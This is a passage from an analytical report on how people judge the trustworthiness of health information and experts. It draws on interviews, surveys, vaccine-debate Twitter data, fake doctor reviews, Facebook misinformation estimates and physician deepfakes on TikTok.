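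The strongest cue, whether a speaker agrees with what you already believe, is not on Goldman's list. Relying on it isn't always a mistake, since readers who were right about vaccines could use their beliefs to reject false posts about them, but it leaves no one better informed than before. Friends and relatives are not on the list either, and they can be kind but wrong about fasting. Distrusting enthusiasm is also a weak defence, because any seller who read the German study could adopt a calmer tone.

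Goldman considers track records perhaps the best evidence a novice can get. Reading that Davis had repeatedly been wrong lowered his reputation among vaccinated participants but made no detectable difference among the unvaccinated. Participants had to believe the corrections to count his statements as errors, and most of the corrections cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Many of the unvaccinated may have trusted that agency less than they trusted Davis, which is the difficulty Levy described.

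## Interviews and surveys: how people say they decide

Interviewers can show people real content and ask what they noticed, instead of choosing the cues for them as experimenters do. In *However I Judge it*, Biermann and Taddicken (2026) asked 33 laypeople to think aloud while judging the speakers in YouTube videos about COVID-19. Some speakers were real experts, and others were "feigned experts", who presented themselves as having relevant expertise they lacked.

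Every participant considered a speaker's background, such as credentials or employer, crucial. They also used many other cues, particularly when they didn't know the channel. TU Braunschweig's *Watchdogs and advocates*, an interview with Taddicken, adds that participants always mentioned formal settings, such as a TV studio, as a reason for trust. Participants also saw a public broadcaster's logo as a reason to trust a speaker. Relying on the logo is reasonable if journalists chose the guest carefully, but anyone can add a logo to a video.

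Participants generally trusted the feigned experts less than the real ones. But a feigned expert could make a good impression if he mentioned his credentials and either looked the part or used scientific jargon. According to Taddicken, fakes who seemed authentic were much harder to spot. We can't estimate from these interviews how often the public would be fooled, because the sample was small and the clips were unusual. The researchers had picked the real and feigned experts whom almost 1,000 people rated most trustworthy in an earlier survey, so the fakes were probably more convincing than most. *A strong voice for expertise* (2024), a TU Braunschweig press release about the same project, called the public "quite capable" of telling real experts from fake ones, which seems a little generous.

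The press release also reports that incomprehensible jargon made scientists seem less trustworthy in the project's experiments, whereas jargon sometimes helped the fake experts in the interviews. Perhaps a few technical terms make a speaker sound knowledgeable, but a speech full of them annoys people.

The "gut feeling" of the title seems to be the overall impression viewers get from comparing a speaker with their idea of a scientist. Many participants had a detailed picture of how scientists behave, and fakes often failed to match it. This method stops working once a fake learns what people expect, and it may also lead viewers to distrust real scientists who don't fit the picture. The picture is also inconsistent, since participants wanted scientists to be objective but also liked a clip in which the virologist Melanie Brinkmann seemed to be speaking from the heart.

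Thinking harder about whom to trust may not help much. In an experiment with a quiz app, 380 people made 21,739 judgments about strangers' personalities from short videos, and they were about as accurate when they relied on intuition as when they deliberated. However, a short video may reveal more about someone's personality than about their medical knowledge, so neither intuition nor deliberation is sure to work as well for judging doctors.

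### What people look for in four countries

Interviews with other groups suggest that many of these habits are widespread. Sathianathan, Mhd Ali and Chong (2025) asked 22 Malaysians how they recognise false health claims (*How the General Public Navigates Health Misinformation on Social Media*). Vandrevala, Hanson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 Black and South Asian people in the UK and observed 38 women at two community events (*Understanding interpretations of credibility, health literacy and health information seeking*). Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) spoke to 22 undergraduates by telephone (*Trust in Digital Sexual Health Information Among Chinese College Students*). Maness and Low (2025) asked 20 people in South Carolina how they decide whether health information is true (*A qualitative analysis of health information seeking among African American adults*).

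| Group | When | Official and professional sources | How they check | Family and other people's experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian social media users | 2022–23 | Ministry of Health, newspapers, verified accounts | Several sources, mainly when the claim matters to them | Older relatives seen as spreading false claims; testimonials hard to dismiss |
| Black and South Asian people in the UK | 2022 | Family doctors, whom South Asian participants trusted more | Online searches, follower counts, reviews | Relatives, religious leaders and people who have had the illness |
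| Chinese students | 2026 | Doctors' accounts, with reservations | Comparing chatbots, search engines and social media | Comment sections, since sex is hard to discuss at home |
| African American adults in South Carolina | 2022 | Doctors, government and university websites | 19 of 20 say they do further research | Family and friends, often before a doctor |

All four groups gave weight to institutions. Some Malaysians thought a claim was probably false if the Ministry of Health did not support it. One was more confident in accounts with a blue tick, the verification badge, which Twitter began selling while these interviews were under way.

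*Communicating COVID-19 vaccine information to Chinese communities in the UK* describes strong trust in doctors and scientists but doubts about people who present themselves as doctors in online videos. One participant would not believe them "without a way of validating those people's profession". Viewers who think of it can check the UK's medical register for speakers who claim to practise there.

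People also distrusted sources with something to sell. A Malaysian respondent said they would definitely look for more information about a small shop selling ointments, and another was angry with people who "are selling hope" to the sick. A Chinese student worried about marketing accounts. This suspicion can extend to medicine. A Black woman in the UK called medical professionals "drug pushers", and a participant in South Carolina complained of deception about medical prices. But the South Carolina group's sources for double-checking information included the websites of Pfizer, the drug company, so not everyone ruled out sources with a commercial interest.

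The groups differed more in whom they could ask. Many South Asian participants in the UK had relatives who worked in healthcare, so they could ask someone who was both family and knowledgeable about health. The Chinese students often had nobody to ask. One said that raising sexual topics in a traditional family could get you scolded, so the internet became indispensable. Because each team asked about a different topic, it's hard to tell whether the differences came from culture or subject matter.

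The wider literature doesn't help much with this problem. *Evaluating online nutrition information* (Omane and Forberger, 2026) reviewed 48 papers on how young adults judge nutrition information. Three quarters of them did not report participants' ethnicity. Clarity was the factor mentioned most often, in 14 papers, which is worrying if easy reading also makes people overestimate what they understand.

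Some participants preferred people with first-hand experience to experts. One South Asian man in the UK said he could only believe someone who had had the illness. This preference isn't limited to minority groups. In *Experimenting with visual content*, which reports on European focus groups, an Italian woman trusted the speakers in a COVID-19 video because she had recently struggled to breathe herself. Someone who has had a stroke knows things about living with one that a neurologist may not, but that experience doesn't show which drug prevents another stroke.

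### Why finding a claim in several places can prove little

Some people cross-check claims against several sources. One Chinese student compared all the search results and assumed a claim was probably correct "if the majority say the same thing". Another asked an AI system first, then a search engine, and then read other people's experiences on the social platform Xiaohongshu.

These three checks may be closer to one, because websites copy one another and a chatbot may have learned from the same pages that the search engine finds. The student's choice of words also matters, because a search for "turmeric cures arthritis" tends to bring up pages that discuss turmeric as a cure. These are versions of Goldman's guru problem, made harder because nobody can identify the guru.

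Suppose that 90% of true health claims and 60% of false ones appear on most of the websites that a student checks. These figures are invented, but popular false claims do spread widely. The likelihood ratio of finding the claim on most sites is then:

0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

A student who started at even odds should now be 60% confident, however many tabs are open. Now suppose that the student asks a pharmacist instead, who confirms 90% of true claims and only 20% of false ones:

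0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5

That one conversation raises the student's confidence to 82%. A check is useful if it would probably have turned out differently had the claim been false. Nine of the South Carolina participants said they discussed what they had found with a health professional, which is probably a better test than another hour of searching Google.

Comment sections can also mislead readers even when every comment is honest. One student felt more confident about a remedy if many commenters had tried it and said it worked. If 1,000 people take a useless remedy for an infection that clears up by itself in 90% of cases, 900 will recover and 100 won't. If one person in 20 from each group leaves a comment, readers will find 45 people praising the remedy and five complaining about it.

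Some health advice in online communities may not come from patients. Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026), in *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, tested whether people could tell AI-written advice about diabetes and back pain from advice written by humans. They found little evidence that participants could. Neither living with the condition nor training in recognising AI text made a difference, and participants often judged by unreliable signs in the writing.

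Cross-checking also takes time and can leave people more confused. The student who trusted majorities once became so confused while searching that they gave up. Others were stuck when doctors contradicted each other. Yet the students kept using information they doubted, partly because ignoring a warning seemed riskier than taking an unnecessary precaution. Shi and colleagues call this "functional trust", meaning enough confidence to act despite continuing doubt. It makes sense for a low-risk precaution like using a condom, but less so for a course of antibiotics, which has risks of its own.

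### What surveys of trust measure

Surveys can show how common an attitude is, which interviews with about 20 people can't, though the answers depend heavily on the question. Between March and November 2022, the US National Cancer Institute asked a nationally representative sample of 5,842 adults how much they would trust information about cancer from various sources. 95% said they would trust doctors "some" or "a lot", compared with 84% for scientists and 70% for government health agencies.

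Researchers who analysed the survey also reported that only 18% had high trust in health information on social media. But that figure comes from a different question, about how much of the health information people see there is false or misleading. Only those who said "none" or "a little" counted as trusting. Someone who follows two excellent doctors there but thinks some of the information is misleading would count as having low trust. For doctors, "some" trust was enough to count as high, so the gap between 95% and 18% is partly a result of the scoring.

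Among people who thought that expert recommendations often conflict, 61% trusted government agencies, compared with 82% of those who saw little conflict. Trust in doctors didn't vary significantly with perceived conflict. The survey can't show whether conflicting advice causes distrust or whether people who already distrust agencies notice more conflicts.

More recent polls also find that people trust their own doctors much more than federal health agencies. In July, the dashboard of KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, showed that a large majority of adults had at least "a fair amount" of trust in their own doctor for reliable health information. Only half said the same of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,904 adults from August 4 to 17. Medical Economics' *The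 trust gap between physicians and federal health agencies has doubled* (2026) reports that 87% of respondents were confident in their own doctor, nurse or other primary care provider, compared with 59% to 61% for the CDC, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health.

Trust in three U.S. health agencies fell from 74–76% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 60–62% in 2026, according to February surveys described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies* (2026). A later KFF poll found that trust in the CDC had held steady for about six months after large declines since 2020.

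People choose their own doctor, at least to some extent, and can leave one they distrust, which they can't do with an agency. Asking about "doctors" in general, or about a doctor they have never met, might show lower trust. The order of questions can also matter. PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* quotes Kathleen Hall Jamieson, Annenberg's director, as saying that one poll made partisan answers more likely by asking about the CDC straight after two political questions.

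The communications firm Edelman (2025) reports that 82% of people worldwide trust their doctor to tell the truth about health, and 72% trust friends and family. About two thirds said that experience of a health condition helps qualify someone as a legitimate health expert. Among people aged 18 to 34, 75% were confident that they could find trustworthy health information and 58% regretted a health decision they had made because of misinformation, so at least 33% must have said both. Edelman concludes that expertise needs better communication, but it sells communication services, so its interpretation deserves more caution than its percentages.

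### How many people ask AI

People can use a source without trusting it, as the Chinese students showed. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) surveyed 1,343 US adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026, and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice. KFF compares this with the 80% who had sought advice from doctors in the past year, the 68% who had used search engines and the 29% who had used social media. Search engines now often show AI-written summaries, so more people have probably read AI health advice than realise it.

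Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* (2026) reports that 65% of those who used AI said one reason was that its information seemed as reliable as a health provider's. Fewer than one in five named the cost of seeing a provider, or not having a regular one, as a major reason. So AI appeals to many people who could see a doctor, though the poll doesn't show whether they were right about its reliability.

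Small differences between such figures mean little. Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media* (2026) reports that 31% of adults in a KFF poll in May used social media for health information at least monthly. In the earlier poll, 29% had used it at all in the past year. Everyone who uses it monthly has also used it in the past year, so the monthly figure should be no higher. The difference probably reflects question wording and chance, unless use rose very quickly.

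### When distrust is reasonable

A patient's experience can give her good grounds for low trust in official sources, which commentators often treat as a problem to correct. Vandrevala and colleagues heard from a South Asian woman who had a pain in her side and could not get an appointment with her GP, the family doctor UK patients usually see first. The practice told her to watch a video and go to the emergency department, which she did not do. When she called again, she got something to take. It took three months to discover that she had a broken bone, which an X-ray showed after the leader of a local charity sent her to hospital.

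Black women at the community events said that men in their community avoided GPs because they expected stigma and discrimination. Another Black woman found that online descriptions of symptoms mentioned rashes, which she doesn't really get, and wondered what the illness would look like on her. The descriptions weren't much use for someone with her skin, though she didn't question the writers' honesty or medical knowledge.

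Two patients can therefore be right to trust the same doctor to different degrees. Suppose that when a GP says a pain is nothing serious, he is wrong 2% of the time with patients he examines carefully and 10% of the time with patients he hurries. A patient who has learned that doctors hurry her should be quicker to ask for a second opinion, because the GP's average error rate would understate her risk.

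But in this example he is still right 90% of the time, even about her. Her experience is a reason to discount his reassurance, but not to believe a herb seller, unless the herb seller is right more often. It is also better evidence of whether he listens than of whether his tablets work. People can easily take distrust too far in this way. One South Asian woman said that homeopathy had done wonders for her when years of ordinary medication hadn't, and she felt that the National Health Service's website left out half the information by not covering it. Clinical trials give no good reason to think that homeopathic remedies work better than a placebo, and she couldn't have learned that from her own recovery.

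Shulman and colleagues cite research on people with complex chronic conditions who thought their clinicians knew too little about those conditions and turned to other patients. Patients with a rare disease may be right about this. A GP might see one case in a career, while an online group contains hundreds of people who have read extensively about the disease. These patients still need someone who can tell them which of the treatments they discuss are supported by evidence.

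The decline in trust in US agencies would be a mistake only if the agencies' advice had stayed as reliable as before. The CDC's director lost her job in August 2025, and leaders of the FDA left in 2026. Another KFF poll found that fewer than half of adults were confident that the CDC and FDA could act independently. People told Annenberg that they trusted medical associations outside government more than the agencies. On vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B, they were nearly four times as likely to prefer the American Academy of Pediatrics' advice as the CDC's. Many Americans have evidently moved their trust to other experts rather than given up on expertise, which is roughly what Grundmann recommends when an institution stops following its own rules. Whether they chose well depends on whether the associations or the agencies are right about the vaccines.

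### What people say and what they do

Nearly everyone interviewed in South Carolina said they did further research on health information. The sample was well educated, and everyone had health insurance. The interviewers' prompts for the question about deciding what is true also included "check with trusted source?" Someone who hears that prompt is unlikely to say they believe the first thing they read.

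Larger surveys suggest that checking is less common. In KFF's May 2026 poll of 2,480 adults, only 36% of those who used social media for health information said they followed up with a doctor at least most of the time. 35% said they consulted another online source that often, and 21% said they checked a health agency's website. Most were still confident that they could tell true information from false.

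Sillence, Branley-Bell and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *A Model of Trust in Online COVID-19 Information and Advice*. In January 2022, they asked 525 people in the UK about one digital source they had used for information about COVID-19. People trusted a source much more if it seemed credible and impartial, but whether they had checked it against other sources did not significantly predict their trust. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because agreeing with a questionnaire statement such as "The advice seemed credible" is nearly the same as saying that you trust the source. Most participants had also used official sources, so they may have felt less need to check.

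All these figures rely on what people report about themselves, which can differ from what they do. In a 2002 *BMJ* study by Gunther Eysenbach and Christian Köhler, focus group participants said they judged health websites by their source, how professional the design was and whether the site seemed scientific or official. The researchers then observed 17 people looking up answers to health questions. Nobody opened an "about us" page or a disclosure statement, and afterwards very few remembered which websites their answers had come from. The study is small and old, and the questions weren't about the participants' own health, so they had less reason to be careful. But the source is even easier to miss today, because an AI-written summary may answer the question before the reader opens a website.

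People may also misjudge which cues sway them. In *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, one group said which attributes of an expert they considered relevant. Another 498 people read short biographies of invented experts, who differed in attributes such as politics, degree, university and years of study. Politics affected these readers' judgments of expertise more than credentials did. In Edelman's survey, 36% acknowledged that they would distrust or leave a health provider whose politics did not match theirs. Others may not realize that politics sways them, or may not want to tell an interviewer.

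Self-reports can't reveal successful deception either. Someone who has believed a fake doctor for years will tell an interviewer that she gets her health information from a doctor. Survey researchers will count her among those who trust medical experts, and she may sincerely say that she always checks credentials. To find out how often this happens, researchers would have to know who respondents' doctors are.

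## Health misinformation in circulation: who spreads it and which cues it carries

Researchers can collect real posts and count how often a cue such as a medical title appears with sound and unsound claims, but they first have to decide which claims are unsound.

### What counts as misinformation

In *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a US National Academies committee defined misinformation about science as information that asserts or implies claims "inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time". Under this definition, people can spread misinformation while sincerely believing it. The committee left out intent because it is hard to establish, and harm partly because researchers still disagree about how much harm misinformation does. Health researchers often use "disinformation" for falsehoods that someone spreads deliberately. *Defining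 Misinformation and Related Terms in Health-Related Literature* adds "malinformation", which is accurate information used in the wrong context.

The words "at the time" make the definition workable, but they also mean that a claim can count as misinformation and later prove correct. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the consensus was that the virus spread through surfaces, so someone who denied this could have been spreading misinformation, even though the consensus later shifted to spread through the air. A post can also become misinformation after it is written. At first nobody knew whether hydroxychloroquine would treat COVID-19, as some people hoped, but within months studies indicated that it didn't, and a hopeful post from before then could become misinformation. The committee also concedes that the journals and official bodies that establish a consensus have power over what counts as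 misinformation, and that they can be biased.

Many researchers avoid these problems by not defining health misinformation. Pope, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Health Misinformation*, cite an estimate that as many as 85% of research papers don't explicitly define it. In the 60 papers they analysed, they found disagreement about who should decide what is misinformation when the evidence is uncertain. Separating unverified claims from false ones, as *Digital health misinformation in Southeast Asia* does with rumours, is a partial solution.

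Researchers usually identify misinformation by its source or by the claim itself. Some count links to websites with a poor record, which misses misleading stories in respectable newspapers. Others count claims that fact-checkers have rated false, so they miss false claims that haven't been checked.

### Doctors on both sides of the vaccine debate

For *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter* (2024), Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues collected 4,276,842 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines from April 2021. To find accounts with a steady audience, they linked two accounts if at least two users had retweeted each of them ten times or more. This produced a network of 7,720 accounts, most of which fell into two large communities. Coders read 392 popular tweets by the best-connected users. Almost all the tweets that took a side favoured the vaccines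 in one community and opposed them in the other.

The team also read the profiles of individuals who tweeted in English. They counted someone as a perceived expert if the profile gave signs of medical or scientific training, such as "Dr", "PhD" or "retired nurse". They included practitioners of alternative medicine but not people who merely found virology exciting. They did not check whether the credentials were real. They also included probable parodies such as "Dr Evil", and doctors of literature whose descriptions stated their field, because someone scrolling through tweets sees only the name. However, about half of the perceived experts mentioned their expertise only in the description, so many readers would have missed it.

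Perceived experts made up 17.2% of individuals in the provaccine community (386 accounts) and 9.8% in the antivaccine community (185 accounts). These figures give a likelihood ratio based on real accounts:

0.172 / 0.098 = 1.76

A reader who started at even odds and then noticed a medical title should have been 64% confident that the account was provaccine. Using this figure to judge reliability assumes that the provaccine community is the reliable one. That is reasonable for the main question of whether people should get vaccinated, but not for every tweet, because users on either side could be right or wrong about a particular side effect.

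An expert title was a less useful cue among the most prominent accounts. Harris and colleagues ranked users by degree centrality (the number of other accounts they shared an audience with) and by PageRank, which gives extra weight to sharing an audience with well-connected accounts. On both measures, perceived experts held 20% of the top 50 places in the antivaccine community, about twice their share of its members. In the provaccine community, their share of the top 50 was 1.6 times their share of members, or about 28% of the places.

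| Cue | Provaccine | Antivaccine | Likelihood ratio for being provaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual has signs of expertise | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| One of the 50 most central individuals has signs of expertise | About 28% | 20% | 1.4 |
| A perceived expert shared no link to a low-quality website | 99% | 70% | 1.4 |

Five of the ten users with the strongest links to both communities were perceived experts. Four of them made technical arguments for the vaccines and corrected misunderstandings, while the fifth made dramatic claims about risks.

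To test whether credentials themselves attracted attention, the team matched each perceived expert with three other users who had similar follower counts, posting habits and other characteristics. In the antivaccine community, perceived experts were 1.43 times as likely to get retweets on their median post (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.99), though not significantly more likely to get likes on it. The benefit of credentials did not differ significantly between the antivaccine and provaccine communities, although the team had expected it to be larger in the antivaccine one because a doctor who opposes vaccines is surprising. Still, people who distrust the medical establishment do seem to value a doctor who agrees with them. Matching on follower count may understate the advantage, since a title could be one reason an account has so many followers.

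### Citations as a cue

Links to research were no better as a sign of reliability. In both communities, perceived experts shared academic papers more often than other users did. Among users without credentials, those in the antivaccine community shared papers more often than those in the other community, so a link from such a user was evidence that the account opposed the vaccines (a likelihood ratio below 1). Harris and colleagues didn't examine whether users described the papers correctly, and some of the papers may have been retracted.

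Links to low-quality websites separated the communities much better. About 30% of antivaccine users shared at least one, whether or not they had credentials, compared with about 0.8% of provaccine users. Such a link was a strong warning sign, but the absence of one was little reassurance, because 70% of antivaccine perceived experts didn't share any that month. To use this cue, readers also need to know which websites are low-quality. The team used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, but someone who already trusts an antivaccine doctor may not trust those who rate the doctor's favourite websites. Levy's objection to Anderson applies here too.

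Health educators often encourage people to trust science, but Harris and colleagues warn that this could backfire by leading people to follow an antivaccine doctor with a long list of references. They would prefer to teach people how science works and how to evaluate sources, and they want platforms to verify credentials. Verification would remove some impostors, but it would not stop a real cardiologist from spreading false claims about vaccines.

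It is better to ask what most experts think, as Goldman and Anderson suggest, but social media is a bad place to find out. Of the 571 perceived experts in the two communities, 185 (32%) were antivaccine. (The paper gives 28.9%, which doesn't match its counts.) Surveys of medical staff, including the Czech one, found broad support for COVID-19 vaccination, so someone who used Twitter to gauge doctors' opinions would have greatly overestimated the opposition.

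### Posts that sell medical tests

Many misleading posts come from people who support medicine and want to sell more of it. *Social Media Posts About Medical Tests With Potential for Overdiagnosis* analysed 982 Instagram and TikTok posts from accounts with a combined 194 million followers. The posts were about a test for many cancers at once, full-body MRI scans, and tests of testosterone, gut bacteria and anti-Müllerian hormone, which is related to a woman's egg supply. All of these tests can lead to overdiagnosis, which means finding an abnormality that would never have caused harm. Patients may then have treatment they don't need.

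Benefits appeared in 87.1% of the posts and harms in 14.7%. Only 6.4% cited scientific evidence, while 33.9% told a personal story and about half encouraged viewers to get the test. Of the account holders, 68.0% had a financial interest, but the share who told their viewers about it could be much lower.

Goldman's advice to consider a source's interests works fairly well here. Public Health Post's *Misleading Information About Popular Medical Tests on Social Media* reports that influencers without financial ties were more likely to mention a test's harms and less likely to simply promote it. But a viewer may see only an enthusiastic woman in a hospital gown, which makes it hard to find out whether she has such ties.

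A medical qualification was also a useful cue. The odds that a post mentioned harms were 4.49 times as high if a physician had posted it. That sounds reassuring, but harms were so rarely mentioned that most physicians' posts must have left them out too. Even if 14.7% of other people's posts had mentioned harms, the figure for physicians would have been:

- Odds for other people's posts = 0.147 / 0.853 = 0.172
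- Odds for physicians' posts = 0.172 × 4.49 = 0.774
- Share of physicians' posts = 0.774 / 1.774 = 44%

The 14.7% average includes physicians, so the share for other people must have been lower. That means the physicians' share must have been below 44%, if the published odds ratio is treated as a simple comparison between the two groups. Physicians did better than other people posting on these platforms, but most of their posts still did not mention the risks.

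The researchers searched by keyword from new accounts and excluded posters with fewer than 1,000 followers, so their percentages describe what someone looking for these tests might find. They may not match what the platforms' algorithms show to everyone else. The researchers also looked only at tests that are easy to oversell, so posts about something like blood pressure checks might be more balanced.

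### Fake reviews of real doctors

Patients who can't judge a doctor's skill often read other patients' reviews, which doctors can fake. In a 2026 paper in the journal *Internet Research*, Aishwarya Deep Shukla, Jie Mein Goh and Laksh Agarwal studied 35,000 reviews of doctors in India from 2015 to 2017. According to Medical Economics' *Patients trust fake physician reviews more than real ones, study finds* (2026), 8,313 of the reviews were fake. Doctors and clinic staff had written them by exploiting a security flaw in a system that invited patients to review their appointments.

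Researchers often have to guess which reviews are fake. In this case, they reported the flaw to the platform, which identified and verified the fakes (Thompson, 2026, *Fake Doctor Reviews Look More Trustworthy Than Real Ones, Study Finds*). Shukla had already used a similar approach in a 2019 doctoral thesis and, in *Online Doctor Reviews*, called it an "incidental honeypot" because an easy opening attracts cheats and reveals who they are. The fakes were 24% of the reviews, but the share could be much lower on platforms where cheating is harder.

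In a sample of 5,000 reviews from one platform, the fake ones were longer than the genuine ones and contained more about symptoms, diagnoses, medicines and treatment. A real patient may write only that the doctor was kind, to protect her privacy, which isn't a concern for someone inventing a patient. The fake reviews also received more "helpful" votes. Detail therefore makes a review seem more reliable, even though it was more common in the fakes on this platform.

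The headlines overstate the finding about trust. The platform's users cast the helpful votes, but the trustworthiness scores came from large language models that the researchers used in place of human raters. The researchers acknowledge that such models can be biased or produce false information. The study therefore shows that users found the fakes more helpful, which is not quite the same as trusting them more. It doesn't show that anyone chose a worse doctor as a result, and a doctor who benefits from fakes may still be a good one.

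Thompson reports Shukla's advice to look for consistent themes across reviews and to be wary of unusually private medical details. The advice about private details follows directly from the results. Relying on consistent themes is risky, since reviews all written by the same staff member would also be consistent. Shukla also says that AI now helps people write detailed fake reviews in bulk, though it helps honest patients write better reviews too.

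### Reach multiplied by persuasion

The influence of misinformation depends on how many people see it and how convincing it is. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, estimated both for 13,206 web links about COVID-19 vaccines. They ran experiments with 18,725 participants to measure how vaccine stories changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of the other links, and combined these predictions with how often US Facebook users had seen each link.

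A story's total effect depends on both how many people see it and how much it changes their intentions. Suppose a false story lowers the intention to get vaccinated by 2 percentage points among the million people who see it, while a milder story lowers it by half a point among 50 million. If intentions translated directly into behaviour, the false story would deter 20,000 people from getting vaccinated and the milder one 250,000.

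Facebook showed the same pattern. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered vaccination intentions more per view than unflagged links that cast doubt on the vaccines, but far fewer people saw the flagged links. The researchers estimated that flagged links lowered intentions by 0.05 percentage points per US user and unflagged links by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* equates the larger effect with about 3 million people.

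The most striking example was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, more than 50 million Facebook users viewed the story, and it got over six times as many views as all the flagged links combined.

A careful reader could have checked this story in most of the ways that people describe in interviews. It came from an established newspaper, the death was real, and the headline went on to say that the CDC was investigating. What the reader needed was some idea of how many such deaths to expect by chance. Suppose that one in 1,000 adults of a certain age dies each year. If 10 million of them were vaccinated, about 385 would die within two weeks even if the vaccine were harmless:

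10,000,000 × 0.001 × 2/52 = 385

A single death is therefore very weak evidence about whether a vaccine is dangerous, though it can be a good reason for the CDC to investigate. Whether the story was misinformation depends on whether it implied that the vaccine caused the death. Reasonable people could disagree about that, so a platform could hardly delete the story as false.

The estimates may be too low because they cover only links, which leaves out videos, photographs and text that users posted directly on Facebook. They may also be too high, since participants in an experiment have to look at stories they might scroll past at home, and people who say they're less likely to get vaccinated may still do it. VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, which discusses the research, notes that stories were most damaging when they implied that vaccines were a health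 risk.

### Whether people are as gullible as feared

Some researchers think the alarm about misinformation is exaggerated. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), Ceren Budak, Duncan Watts and colleagues argue that most people see little false content and that exposure is concentrated among a small fringe who look for it. Watts also co-wrote the Facebook study. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to persuade of claims that conflict with what they already believe. That fits the experiments on social media posts, in which readers' own beliefs affected how credible they found a post more than anything else.

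The Facebook results partly support this view, since the flagged falsehoods reached few people and so had little overall effect. The Twitter data also fit, because hardly anyone outside the antivaccine community shared low-quality websites. But the average effect can be small even when a few people are strongly affected. If the whole 0.05-point drop came from 1% of Facebook users, their intentions fell by an average of 5 points.

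The *Chicago Tribune* story is harder to fit into this debate because it reached far beyond any fringe, and readers weren't gullible to believe an accurate report in a major newspaper. Teaching them to spot fake news wouldn't have helped, but a sentence about expected deaths might have.

Doctors tend to be more worried than these researchers. McGill University's *Expert* (2026) cites a Canadian Medical Association survey in which 97% of doctors said they had stepped in after a patient followed false or misleading health information from the internet. That shows that nearly every doctor has seen the problem, but not that it is common among patients. If just one patient in 500 had needed such help, and each doctor had seen 2,000 patients, 98% of doctors would have met at least one:

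1 − (499/500)^2000 = 0.98

### From posts to beliefs and behaviour

A retweet doesn't show that someone believes a claim. Harris and colleagues point out that vaccine opponents may share a report of a side effect as a warning, while supporters may share it to show how rare the side effect is. The team also couldn't see how many people read a tweet without reacting. Most of the 5.4 million users in the conversation were not in the network, which included only accounts that the same people retweeted repeatedly.

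Even if researchers knew what everyone had read and believed, they would still have to separate cause from effect. Someone who has already decided against a vaccine may look for a doctor who agrees with her and follow antivaccine accounts. She would remain unvaccinated, but not because of those accounts. Matching users on follower counts can't solve this, because it doesn't show why their readers chose them. Adams et al. (2023), in *(Why) is misinformation a problem*, question whether efforts to reduce misinformation are in proportion to its actual effects, as researchers haven't established that the beliefs cause harmful behaviour. This doesn't mean misinformation is harmless, and the National Academies' *Science Misinformation, Its Origins and Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* calls for more funding to study how it affects communities and society.

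Random assignment would settle much of the question of whether health misinformation changes behaviour, but it would be unethical to show patients a false cancer cure every day for a year to see who gives up chemotherapy. Researchers can more easily give people accurate information and track what they do, as the Czech team did when they told people how many doctors trusted the vaccines. Such trials can show that a correct belief changes behaviour, but a long-held false belief may be much harder to shift.

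## Audits and case reports of AI-made doctors and chatbots that claim credentials

In April 2021, when Harris and colleagues collected their tweets about vaccines, anyone who wanted to pose as a doctor on video usually had to appear on camera or hire an actor. AI software has since removed that obstacle. People now use it to fake medical authority in three main ways:

- They make a real doctor appear to say something the doctor never said, which is a physician deepfake.
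- They invent a doctor, with a name, a face and often a consulting room. This kind of character is an AI persona.
- They set up a chatbot that presents itself as a licensed professional. This is also an AI persona, but it can answer questions.

Physician deepfakes vary, and *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) sorts them into types. The distinction that matters most to a viewer checking a speaker is whether the face belongs to a real doctor, because a search for that doctor will turn up real credentials.

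### Deepfakes of real doctors

On 11 August 2025, a colleague emailed David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, to ask whether he knew he was on TikTok. He had never used it. According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, someone had altered footage of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference so that he seemed to be explaining "thermometer leg", supposedly a symptom of menopause in which a woman who gets too hot at night sticks one leg out of bed. The fake professor then recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company, and mentioned a link in his profile.

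A viewer who looked up Taylor-Robinson would have been reassured, because he is a real doctor at a real university and had spoken at that conference. The best clue was his specialty, since he works on children's health and inequality, not menopause. One friend said his wife had almost believed the video until their daughter said it was obviously fake. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a research review, borrows the term "embodied authority transfer" for this technique, in which a clinician's face or voice makes a false claim more credible.

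The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, who also seemed to be talking about menopause. A viewer who compared the two men would have thought that both senior figures were interested in the subject, although neither had talked about it.

TikTok took at least six weeks to remove the Taylor-Robinson video after he found out about it. When his university complained, TikTok replied that it had found no violations. After he and his children reported the posts, TikTok decided they broke its rules and stopped recommending them, but left them up. It banned the account only after Full Fact got in touch on 24 September, and blamed a moderation error. By then the video had more than 365,000 views.

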